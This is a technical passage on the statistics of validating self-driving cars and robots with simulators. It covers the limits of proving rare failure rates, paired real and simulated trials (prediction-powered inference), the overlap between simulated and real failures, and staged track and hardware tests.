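3.4% + 1.645 × 0.81% ≈ 4.7%.

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 real scenarios and 50,000 simulated ones | 0.7% | 5.0% |
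| The same 500 real scenarios alone | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The interval from the real data alone is narrower at both ends. The normal approximation slightly understates its upper limit. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives about 5.1%, which makes the two upper limits practically equal. With either method, improving the simulator and running it more than 50,000 times has not lowered the upper limit by a worthwhile amount.

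Zhao and colleagues note that the interval from simulation may be tighter on one side than the interval from real data alone. They consider it more useful in practice because the developer can narrow it by certifying a smaller ε or adding simulated runs. Neither would help much in this example. With infinitely many runs and the same simulated rate, the upper limit would fall only to 2.83% + 2%, or 4.83%. The certification test limits how small ε can be. To pass at 95%, there must be at least a 95% probability that s falls short of r by no more than ε. Under the normal approximation, s + ε must then be at least 1.645 standard errors above r, and that standard error includes the sampling error of the 500 real trials. So, apart from chance variation between batches of simulated runs, the simulated rate plus ε is still at least 4.7%.

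The calculation doesn't work at all for failures as rare as those in the running example. If 10,000 real trials show no failure, r is zero, and the formula for its standard error also gives zero. The test would then treat the real failure rate as known exactly and certify the simulator to within about 1.2 in a million, even though the trials can't exclude a real rate of 300 in a million. Zhao and colleagues exclude such cases, noting that the normal approximation fails when failures are very rare, and propose a Bayesian version of the measure as future work. They also note that relative error often matters more than absolute error in real safety cases. In the running example, a tolerance of two percentage points is 2,000 times the target.

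The paper also suggests that certification would be easier under a definition that reflects the direction of the error, since simulated failures that never happen on the road (false alarms) may be tolerable, whereas hazards that the simulator misses are catastrophic. The developer would then not have to bound the false alarms. But the second world in the proof contains only missed failures, so the number of real trials would still be of the order of 1/q.

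### Older limits on what testing can show

The argument extends a result that is older than modern driving simulators. Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how anyone could show that software met the requirements then common in critical systems, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for the systems of a civil airliner. They assumed that failures occur at a constant average rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is then

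t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failing can give only even odds that it will run another t₀ hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the odds are even for the next 1,000. For even odds on a billion hours, the system must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix removes a fault that rarely caused failures.

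They also considered other evidence a developer might offer. A good record with earlier products adds little when there are few of them. If all eight earlier projects succeeded, an observer who started without an opinion should put the ninth's chance of success at 9/10. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real thing. A simulator is also a description of the surroundings, so it may differ from them too.

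That leaves prior belief, meaning confidence the observer had before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants even odds on a million hours, and is prepared to test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed in the million hours beforehand. The two worlds show the same thing. Suppose the developer initially gives the second world, with its hidden failures, a probability of 10%. After 10,000 natural trials that all match the simulator, Bayes' rule reduces this to

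(0.10 × 0.914) / (0.10 × 0.914 + 0.90) ≈ 9.2%.

Nearly all of the developer's final confidence was there at the start.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A perfect record is unlikely, so more realistic figures are higher. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation among other ways to supplement road tests, but expected uncertainty to remain.

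Accepting less confidence still leaves a large data requirement. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to about 64 million, a factor of 4.3. The running example would still need about 69,000 natural trials.

One criticism of their calculation is that it ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the calculation with colleagues argues that any company developing a vehicle would take many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the first drive. The better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The researcher still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily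 on confidence beforehand.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) give the name "curse of rarity" to the problem that safety-critical events are rare in spaces with very many variables, so most of the data a developer collects contain little information about them. This differs from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, a grid with ten values for each of ten variables has 10 billion points.

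In a preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) quantify this for neural network training, which repeatedly estimates how to adjust the network's parameters. If only a share ρ of the data affects this estimate on average, and the rest adds noise of similar size, the variance of an estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that ignores the uninformative part. When one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times as large. Training only on the rare events could reduce it, but Liu and Feng warn that these events are difficult to identify. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses that it handled well.

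Both curses apply to the gap between simulation and reality. Even a developer who assumes the gap changes only gradually between tested points would need a grid of tests, and driving has too many variables for such a grid to be feasible.

Rarity also affects the simulator. Liu and Feng observe that errors in modelling how other road users behave cause gaps between simulation and reality, and that dangerous behaviour is hard to model because it occurs perhaps once in a million cases. A simulator trained on recorded traffic has very few examples of the behaviour that leads to crashes, so it may well be least accurate there. The shortage of data that prevents the developer from detecting missed failures therefore also helps to cause them, which makes something like the second world more plausible than it first looked.

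### The argument applied to deployment

The closest published argument to this one is in Koopman and Wagner's *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They imagine a developer who simulates 10 billion miles, bases the simulations on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. They argue that even if the road tests pass without incident, the developer won't know how the car handles events too rare to have appeared in the recordings or the tests.

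Suppose there are ten kinds of event that each occur once in 100 million miles on average, and that the car would cause a fatal accident in any kind that engineers hadn't seen in the recordings. Each kind has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million recorded miles, so about four will be missing. Together, those four occur about once every 25 million miles, so the car would cause fatal accidents about four times as often as human drivers. Yet there is a two in three chance that none of the four would turn up in 10 million miles of road tests. The 10 billion simulated miles wouldn't contain them either, because engineers wouldn't have known to include them.

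Koopman and Wagner describe the result as circular, because only large-scale driving can resolve the uncertainty, but the developer can't justify driving on that scale while the uncertainty is so large. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the required miles, whereas 10,000 cars would need six weeks. A fleet like Waymo's can now collect evidence on this scale, but only after its cars have started carrying passengers.

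### Which premise each reply gives up

Koopman and Wagner avoid the circularity by not requiring high confidence before deployment. They would let a developer deploy on a reasonable expectation of safety, based on as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering and a strong safety culture. The developer would then have to reduce the uncertainty over time by monitoring the cars closely and responding to near misses as well as crashes. Passengers and other road users would bear the remaining risk in the meantime. A Bayesian who starts with a favourable prior instead drops the requirement that the claim hold whatever the real world is like.

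Littlewood and Strigini preferred to avoid needing such a low failure rate where possible, by designing the surrounding system to rely less on the software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further safety required. There are fewer ways to do this for a car on a public road, although an independent emergency brake works on the same principle.

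The remaining replies try to keep both the target and the confidence, or most of them, while making better use of the simulator or of existing data:

- Pairing real with simulated trials saves the most when failures are frequent enough to appear in the real trials. To that extent it gives up the premise that the target is tiny compared with the number of trials.
- Staging real tests where the simulator predicts failure gives up the premise that every real trial is a natural trial.
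- Extrapolating from near misses gives up the premise that the developer assumes nothing about untested scenarios. It assumes that the frequency of close calls follows a pattern that continues all the way to a crash.
- Validating the simulator's parts and physics gives up the same premise, on the grounds that a model of brakes or sensors that is accurate in many tests will stay accurate in new combinations of conditions.
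- Reusing failure data from earlier software versions or other vehicles gives up the premise that all real data come from natural trials of the present system. It also requires an assumption about how much the old failures reveal about the new software.

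## How many real trials a simulator saves

The simulator was redundant in the last section because almost none of the real trials would end in failure. When failures are common enough to appear in real trials, as with many robots that handle objects, a simulator can replace some of those trials. The number depends mainly on how well the simulated outcomes match the real ones, scenario by scenario.

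### Correcting a simulated average with paired trials

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a warehouse robot drops parcels. In 200 paired trials, the real robot drops 30 parcels (15%) and the simulated robot drops 24 (12%). The developer also runs 20,000 further simulated trials from the same operational distribution, and the simulated robot drops 10% of the parcels. The developer then combines the results in three steps:

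1. Average the many simulated trials, which gives 10%.
2. Work out the mean difference between real and simulated outcomes in the paired trials, which is 15% − 12%, or 3 percentage points.
3. Add the two, which gives an estimated real rate of 13%.

The estimate has no systematic error, however bad the simulator is, because the second step uses real outcomes to measure and correct the simulator's bias. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and the correction the rectifier.

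The same sum can be arranged as 15% − (12% − 10%). The simulated robot dropped parcels more often in the 200 paired scenarios than it did overall, which suggests that those scenarios happened to be harder than usual. The developer therefore lowers the real result by 2 percentage points to correct for this. Control variates, an older method, uses the same reasoning. The adjustment makes sense only to the extent that scenarios that are hard in simulation are also hard in reality, so the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight β. Setting β to 1 gives the three steps above.

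Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the best weight and how much it saves. Let R be the real outcome and S the simulated one, with n paired trials and k further simulated runs. For a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(R − βS)/n + β² Var(S)/k.

This is a quadratic in β, and at its minimum the variance is

(Var(R)/n) × [1 − ρ² k/(k + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in paired trials. The first factor is the variance that the n real trials would have on their own. As the number of simulated runs grows, the bracket approaches 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most 25% of the real trials, and a correlation of 0.9 saves at most 81%.

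If both robots dropped the parcel in 18 of the 200 pairs, the correlation is 0.62 and the best weight β is about 0.68. The estimate becomes 13.6%, and it is as precise as an estimate from about 323 real trials alone. Setting β to 1 reduces the variance by 30% instead of 38%.

A different estimator wouldn't help much. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that 1 − ρ² is a theoretical limit: when both the outcomes and the predictions are yes-or-no, no estimator that is unbiased in large samples can do better with the same predictions.

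### Savings in robot manipulation

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm and called the method SureSim. They trained the arm's software to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success) and averaged the scores over five starting positions. They also generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and repeated the attempts in simulation.

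The real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulated objects, SureSim's 90% confidence interval was 14% narrower than the interval from the real trials alone, which is equivalent to saving more than 25% of the real trials. Under the formula above, the saving could be about 48%. SureSim probably saves less because it always uses a weight of 1, and because its intervals are valid for any number of trials, whereas the formula describes only the variance.

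The researchers then tested π0, a general-purpose robot model, after fine-tuning it on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim saved more than 20% of the trials. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder, but it couldn't predict the smaller differences that remained. A correlation measured on one mix of scenarios therefore may not hold for a narrower mix.

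Badithela and colleagues also state that, at full weight, simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. Running more simulations doesn't remove this limit. When they reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 runs, SureSim's interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000.

The researchers' guarantee requires the additional simulated scenarios to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In practice, they took the extra objects from a public collection of 3D models and removed those with no counterpart among the real objects. They would have preferred thousands of real objects with matching models, but no such collection exists.

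### Savings in driving

Sim2Val achieved much larger savings on a continuous measurement, the distance to the nearest other vehicle. Luo and colleagues used a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives. They compared the real and simulated distances for 138 drives through intersections, and added 781 simulated runs with no matching real drive. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the variance of the estimated mean distance fell by 82.9%. Reaching the same variance with real drives alone would have required 807 of them.

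The number of simulated runs limited the saving here. At a correlation of 0.995, the formula allows a 99% reduction when simulated runs are unlimited. Each simulated run also started from a recording of the real run it was paired with, so an intersection that was crowded in the real run was crowded in the simulation too.

Simulation helped less with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 real trials, but the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, so control variates reduced the variance by just 0.3%. They then used 40 of the pairs of real and simulated results to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This improved the correlation, but those 40 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate itself, and the overall reduction in variance was about 6%.

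Sim2Val's confidence intervals depend on a variance that the tester has to estimate from the same small sample. Badithela and colleagues object that these intervals can miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. In their tests, which used one simulation in place of reality, the problem appeared to get worse as they added simulated runs.

Exact pairing is often impossible. A tester may need a motion-tracking system, for example, to recreate the position of two blocks on a table. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the outcome from easily collected information such as a camera image. The network can train on data from simulators, other countries or earlier software, and its predictions then serve as a control variate. This reduced the variance by 15% to 20% when American test results were used to help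 evaluate a driving model in Germany, and by up to 38.4% in another driving experiment. The real trials in the final estimate must still come from the operational distribution.

### A hybrid protocol with three small samples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built prediction-powered inference into MetaFine, a benchmark for delicate robot tasks. A laboratory scans its workspace, and the platform turns the uploaded scan into a simulated copy. The platform also specifies the positions to test, so that results from different laboratories are comparable.

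To test this protocol, researchers had a robot arm grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They tested two models, π0 and its successor π0.5. For each model they ran three sets of 20 paired trials and 1,000 further simulations, plus 300 real trials as a reference. The reference success rate for π0.5 was 65%. The real trials in each set gave 75%, 55% and 75% on their own, while the corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%. The correction reduced the standard deviation across the sets from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6 for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0.

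These improvements are larger than the paired trials can explain. In the 60 pairs for π0.5, the real and simulated arms both succeeded in 29, both failed in 12, only the real arm succeeded in 12, and only the simulated arm succeeded in 7, which gives a correlation of about 0.32. For π0 the correlation is about 0.48. With correlations of this size, even the best weight would reduce the standard deviation by only about 5% for π0.5 and 12% for π0. At the full weight that Xu and colleagues used, the formula predicts that the correction would instead increase the standard deviation, by about 20% for π0.5 and 3% for π0. A standard deviation calculated from three estimates is very uncertain, so much of the apparent gain may be luck.

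### The best simulator for a fixed number of real trials

Chen and Weng's betting method doesn't need pairs. It extends *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which used bets to weight the real results and produce a single estimate. The newer method produces an interval, which the tester can check after every real trial, stopping at any point without weakening the guarantee.

Chen and Weng ask which simulator would give the tightest result for a fixed budget of real trials. The answer depends on the method:

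- For the bound by Vincent and colleagues, which adds an assumed gap to the simulated failure rate, the best simulator is one whose real gap equals the assumed one.
- For SureSim, it is a simulator whose error is the same in every trial. A simulator that always scores the robot 0.2 too low is as useful as a perfect one.
- For the betting method, it is a simulator with the same mean and variance as the real outcomes, even if it can't predict individual trials.

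A developer who doesn't know which simulator is best can give the betting method a large bank of them. The penalty for having to find the best one grows only with the logarithm of the bank's size, and it shrinks with more real trials. A small bank also works if one simulator clearly predicts better than the rest. In the test on a humanoid robot, three well-separated simulators did about as well as much larger banks and narrowed the interval faster at the start.

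These ideal simulators are hard to find for failures. The error on a yes-or-no outcome can be constant only if the simulator is right every time or wrong every time. The betting method's ideal simulator must already have the correct failure rate, because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance.

Even this ideal simulator would save the developer in the running example very few trials. Suppose the gambler knows that the real failure rate is 1 in a million and bets against the candidate value of 10 in a million. The best bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.000009 after each trial without a failure and by 0.1 after each failure. The natural logarithm of wealth then grows by an average of 6.7 millionths per trial, so twentyfold growth takes about 447,000 natural trials. This is within the 300,000 to 474,000 that the developer needs without a simulator.

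### Rare failures and the overlap

How large can ρ be when the outcome is a rare failure? Suppose that the real and simulated failure rates both equal p. Let the overlap ω be the share of real failures that also occur in simulation. The system then fails in both versions of a scenario with probability ωp, so the covariance of the two outcomes is ωp − p². Each outcome has a variance of p − p², and therefore

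ρ = (ωp − p²)/(p − p²) = (ω − p)/(1 − p) ≈ ω.

When failures are rare, the correlation roughly equals the share of failures that simulation and reality have in common. Scenarios in which both succeed make up nearly all of the trials but add almost nothing to the correlation.

At a real failure rate of 1 in a million, estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% takes 100 million natural trials, which contain 100 failures on average. (This is a more demanding task than showing that the rate is below 10 in a million.) Pairing reduces the number of trials to about 1 − ω² of the original:

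| Overlap | Natural trials needed | Real failures expected | Missed failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 100 | 100 |
| 0.625 | 61 million | 61 | 23 |
| 0.9 | 19 million | 19 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 2 million | 2 | 0.02 |

In the track tests described earlier, five of the eight runs were unsafe, which would correspond to an overlap of 0.625 if the share were the same for real failures as for simulated ones. All these figures assume an unlimited number of simulated runs. In practice, the developer would need billions, or fewer with importance sampling.

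A simulator saves about the same percentage of real trials when failures are common. A robot that fails in one trial out of ten needs about 900 real trials for a standard error of 10%, and an overlap of 0.9 lowers this to about 190. Those 190 trials contain 19 failures, the same number as in the table's 19 million trials. The number of failures the tester has to see depends on the overlap, and seeing that many takes more trials when failures are rarer.

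If the simulated failure rate differs from the real one, ρ² is approximately the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, multiplied by the share of simulated failures that are real. False alarms also reduce the saving. A simulator that reproduces every real failure but adds nine false alarms for each has a ρ² of 0.1, so the developer would still need 90 million trials.

Chen and colleagues found this effect in medical images. They asked how many skin images a pathologist must confirm to detect a one-point change in the prevalence of melanoma, which was 1.8%. Their best image classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time. Adding 10,000 images assessed only by the classifier reduced the number of confirmed images needed from 1,334 to 1,296, or 3%. But when they compared two types of pancreas cell that were about equally common, a good classifier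 reduced the number of labels needed from 785 to 306. Even at 1.8%, melanoma is 18,000 times as common as the failures in the running example.

Chance can also lower the overlap, even if the simulator is accurate. Badithela and colleagues note that a real robot may succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position because of small, uncontrollable disturbances. Suppose a car crashes half the time in certain recorded conditions, and an accurate simulator reproduces that rate. When the real car crashes, a single simulated run has only a 50% chance of crashing too. With an overlap of 0.5, pairing saves 25% of the trials.

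The tester can save more trials by running the simulator many times for each real trial and averaging the results, as Badithela and colleagues did with 20 slightly different positions around each real one. For a rare failure, ρ² is then about equal to the average failure probability that an accurate simulator gives to the scenarios in which the system really failed. In the example this is 0.5, so averaging doubles the saving from 25% to 50%. To save 90% of the trials, the simulator would have to give an average failure probability of 90% to the scenarios that end in a real crash and almost none to the rest.

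### Only failures reveal the overlap

The figures in the table also assume that the developer knows the overlap. In the last row, an overlap of 0.99 reduces the requirement to 2 million trials, and about 98% of such tests contain no missed failure. But if the overlap were only 0.5, 37% of tests that size would still contain no missed failure, so a developer who sees none can't tell whether the simulator is excellent or poor.

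The 10% standard error can also mislead, because the error is usually tiny but occasionally large. In most tests of 2 million trials, simulation and reality always agree and the estimate is almost exactly right. In a few, a missed failure or a false alarm changes the estimate by 0.5 in a million, which is half the true rate. When there is no disagreement, the variance formula gives a standard error of about zero for the correction. Risk Estimation Fidelity had the same defect when no failures occurred.

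The overlap is a share of the real failures, so more trials without failures wouldn't help. To show with 95% confidence that the overlap is at least 0.9, the developer needs 29 real failures, all reproduced by the simulator, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. Showing that it is at least 0.99 takes 299. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, collecting 299 failures takes about 299 million natural trials, three times as many as estimating the failure rate directly.

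An overlap of 0.9 is more practical. Collecting 29 failures takes about 29 million natural trials, so a developer with a very good simulator could save most of the 100 million. This might be worthwhile for a fleet with a huge number of real trials. But a developer with 10,000 trials will almost certainly have no failures from which to estimate the overlap, which is why simulation can help so little in the two-world proof.

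Estimating a correlation takes a lot of data even when failures are common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers test them, says it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart, which is an expensive experiment in robotics. For failures that occur once in a million scenarios, several hundred pairs would normally contain no failures.

### Why continuous measurements do better

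Every drive through an intersection has a smallest distance to another vehicle, and this distance varies between drives, so each of the 138 pairs in Sim2Val contributed to both the mean and the correlation. With a crash rate of 1 in a million, 138 pairs would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including a crash.

However, a precise mean distance isn't enough to work out the failure rate, because rare crashes barely affect an average. Luo and colleagues estimated a mean of 9.6 metres with a standard error of about 0.4 metres. That estimate would look the same whether the car met the target in the running example or missed it by a factor of a hundred.

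A high correlation between distances doesn't guarantee a high overlap between crashes either. Suppose, for example, that real and simulated distances follow a joint normal distribution, and that a failure is a distance so small that it occurs once in a million scenarios. A correlation of 0.995 then gives an overlap of about 0.81, which would reduce 100 million trials to 35 million. With a correlation of 0.9, the overlap is only 0.26 and the developer would still need 93 million. Both results hold only if the relationship found in ordinary driving continues all the way to a crash, and methods that extrapolate from near misses rely on the same assumption.

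Another Sim2Val experiment used a driving simulation in which other cars follow fixed paths to predict the results of a more computationally demanding one in which they react. For the yes-or-no measure of whether the car came within one second of a collision at an intersection, the correlation was 0.43. That limits the saving to 18%, even though both sets of results came from simulators and the event was far more common than a crash.

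The researchers don't present their method as a test for rare failures. Luo and colleagues describe measurements of extreme outcomes as "critical, but not the focus of this work", and X4Val leaves them to future research. Their theory assumes natural trials, but they note that developers tend to collect real data from "interesting" or dangerous scenarios, and they suggest correcting for this with importance sampling. Badithela and colleagues similarly propose concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most. Both ideas could produce more failures per real trial if the tester knows which scenarios are likely to cause them.

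## Real tests staged where the simulator predicts failure

A developer can test how a car reacts to a child running out from behind a parked van by staging the event on a test track, using a van and a child-sized dummy on a motorised platform. Staged tests like this drop the assumption that every real trial is a natural trial. The simulator provides a list of scenarios to stage, and the developer can run a few dozen that would take millions of natural trials to occur by chance.

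### Predicted and missed failures

The real failure rate has a predicted part, from failures that also occur in simulation, and a missed part. Each is the probability of meeting such a scenario multiplied by the probability of failing in it:

p_real = P(S = 1) × P(R = 1 | S = 1) + P(S = 0) × P(R = 1 | S = 0).

As before, S is 1 for a failure in simulation and R is 1 for a failure in reality, so P(S = 1) is the simulated failure rate. Let c, the confirmation rate, stand for P(R = 1 | S = 1), the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. The last product is m, the probability of a missed failure, so

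p_real = p_sim × c + m.

Simulation alone gives p_sim, so the developer needs real tests only to estimate c. In the running example, 100 million simulated scenarios produced 100 crashes. The developer picks 40 of these crashes at random and stages each one on a track. If the real car fails in 25 of them, c is about 62.5% and the predicted part is about 0.6 in a million. The staged tests give this estimate a standard error of about 12% of its value. The simulated count adds an error of about 10%, which a billion simulated runs would reduce to 3%.

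Observing 25 such failures naturally would take about 40 million trials, and the estimate would still have a standard error of a fifth of its value. Matching the precision of the staged tests would take about 100 million trials. Staging needs far fewer because the simulator has already measured how rare these scenarios are, so the real tests only have to measure the probability of failure within them, which is well above zero.

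The upper bound improves much less because the predicted part was already small. With 25 failures in 40 tests, the exact 95% upper limit on c is about 75%. This lowers the limit on the predicted part from 1.18 to 0.89 in a million, so the room for missed failures grows only from 8.8 to 9.1 in a million.

Staging is more valuable when the simulator predicts too many failures. Suppose p_sim is 30 in a million, three times the target, and the real car fails in only 3 of 40 staged tests. Then c is below about 18%, and the predicted part is below about 5.5 in a million. Without the staged tests, the developer could not have ruled out that all the simulated failures were real.

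### Choosing and staging the cases

The 40 cases must represent the simulated failures in proportion to how often they would occur in real use. Suppose that 90% of the simulated failures involve cyclists on wet roads and 10% involve pedestrians at dusk. If the tester stages 20 of each, and the car fails in 10 cyclist cases and 15 pedestrian cases, the raw share is again 25 out of 40. Weighting the two failure rates by these percentages gives the correct confirmation rate of 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 75%, or 52.5%.

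Testers have to be especially careful with cases from a search program, because those cases may all be alike. Warner and colleagues report that their most efficient search for truck crashes tended to find failures that followed a single pattern. Staging 40 versions of that pattern would show how often it leads to failure in a real test, but not how often other patterns do.

The developer also needs to know how often the staged scenarios occur. If a scenario is twice as common as the developer assumed, it contributes twice as much to the real failure rate as estimated, and no track test can reveal the error. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) criticises track tests based on a fixed list of scenarios because their results have no clear relation to safety benefits on the road. It models human driving from 1.3 million miles of recordings and uses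 that model to weight the test results. Other vehicles can supply such recordings, so the developer's own system doesn't have to drive those miles.

A simulated traffic model needs a similar check. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared crashes among simulated human drivers with five years of Michigan crash data. The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and a similar mix of crash types. This match supports the simulator's overall crash frequencies but can hide errors in rarer combinations of conditions.

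Finally, the staged scenario has to trigger the same behaviour as the real one. A dummy may look different to the sensors than a child does, and low sun on a wet road is hard to reproduce on a track. If the tester can't stage some of the simulated failures, the safe course is to count all of those as real. If a fifth of the failures can't be staged and 62.5% of the rest are confirmed, the predicted part would be 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2, or 70%, of the simulated failure rate.

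Some failures are too dangerous to stage. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied software that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees, which could help a car avoid a collision when braking is not enough. The software had succeeded in 90% of trials under its training conditions, but only 16.9% of 1,152 simulated trials with other road surfaces, speeds and settings were acceptable. The researchers used these results to choose safe conditions for testing a real Mini Cooper, rather than to stage the predicted failures. The changes in the car's direction matched the simulation, but the forces on the car and its roll did not. A simulator with these errors could be wrong about when the car rolls over, and testing that directly would risk a rollover.

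### An early track test

The track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* were an early direct check of whether simulated failures also happen in reality. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and studied one scenario, in which a car running the open-source driving software Apollo turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on.

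Three numbers defined each test case: the delay before the pedestrian started walking, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers simulated 1,294 cases, of which 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven cases for the track:

- Two were unsafe in simulation.
- Three were safe in simulation, but their settings were close to those of unsafe cases.
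- Two were safe in simulation and surrounded by other safe cases.

The researchers ran these cases 23 times in total. Five of the eight runs of cases that failed in simulation were unsafe, including the one collision. The cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 real runs (93.3%). The exception was the near-collision, where the distance fell to 1.94 metres instead of the simulated 5.85. In the other two runs of that case, the distance stayed above 5.7 metres.

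Repeated runs of the same case often gave different results. In one of the two simulated failure cases, the smallest distance ranged from 2.06 to 6.19 metres over four runs. In one of the cases near the failures, it ranged from 3.4 to more than 14 metres. Three settings evidently don't describe everything that affects the outcome, so a tester has to repeat the run and treat failure as a probability. The equipment contributed to the variation, since someone had to start the dummy's platform by hand when a countdown ended.

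If the shares from the track applied to all 1,294 cases, the dangerous cases the simulator predicted would make up 2% × 5/8, or about 1.3% of the total, and those it missed would make up 98% × 1/15, or about 6.5%. The missed share is larger, even though it is based on one bad run rather than five, because the simulator rated nearly every case as safe.

These percentages are only an illustration. The researchers picked the cases by hand, and ten of the 15 safe runs came from cases close to simulated failures, which probably inflates the missed part. Even if the eight runs of failure cases were independent and representative, the 95% interval for the confirmation rate would be 24% to 91%. The three settings also followed uniform distributions rather than the behaviour of actual pedestrians. The researchers left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian waited a long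 time before walking, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

The tests did help find faults. In the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. When the researchers reran the simulations with the conditions recorded on the track, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car from simulation alone.

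About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment for the staged tests and another half a day to do around 25 runs. The 40 simulated crashes in the running example would presumably involve different roads and road users. If each needed its own half-day set-up, the same team would spend 20 working days on set-up alone. This is still far more practical than 100 million natural trials.

### Later tests on hardware

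A larger comparison used a small rover that steers by camera. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, searched for patches of image noise that make the rover leave its track. They simulated 600 noise patterns and selected 60 for the real rover, half of which had caused failures in simulation. Each pattern had two simulated runs and one real run, which gave 120 comparisons:

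| | Real failure | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failure | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated success | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons (95%) in which the simulated one failed, but it also failed in 28 of the 59 in which the simulated one succeeded. Sohail and colleagues conclude that a simulator is useful for choosing which cases to test on hardware, but that a simulated success doesn't show that a case is safe. They deliberately gave the real track tighter turns than the simulated one to see whether the results would carry over to another layout, and this may explain some of the missed failures.

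They also report a recall of 67%, the share of real failures that the simulator had predicted. This is the overlap from the previous section, but the figure depends on how the researchers chose the patterns. About half of their comparisons were simulated failures. If only 1% of scenarios were simulated failures, and the failure rates in each row of the table stayed the same, the recall would be about 2%. A tester who stages a balanced set of cases therefore has to reweight the results to estimate the overlap in real use.

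Field tests of drones have confirmed simulated failures at a similar rate. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes simulated tests of how small drones switch between flight modes. In the field, researchers reproduced four of the six faults they had found in simulation. The other two involved the drone's response to a virtual boundary and its emergency actions, both of which the simulator represented incorrectly.

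Track tests can also combine a real car with virtual traffic. Liu and colleagues tested the open-source driving software Autoware in about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track in Michigan. The virtual drivers were trained to make dangerous moves more often than human drivers do. After correcting for this with importance sampling, the researchers estimated about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, a thousand times the human rate. They then ran a real car with Autoware on the empty track while a computer sent it the positions of virtual cars, which it could hit without damage.

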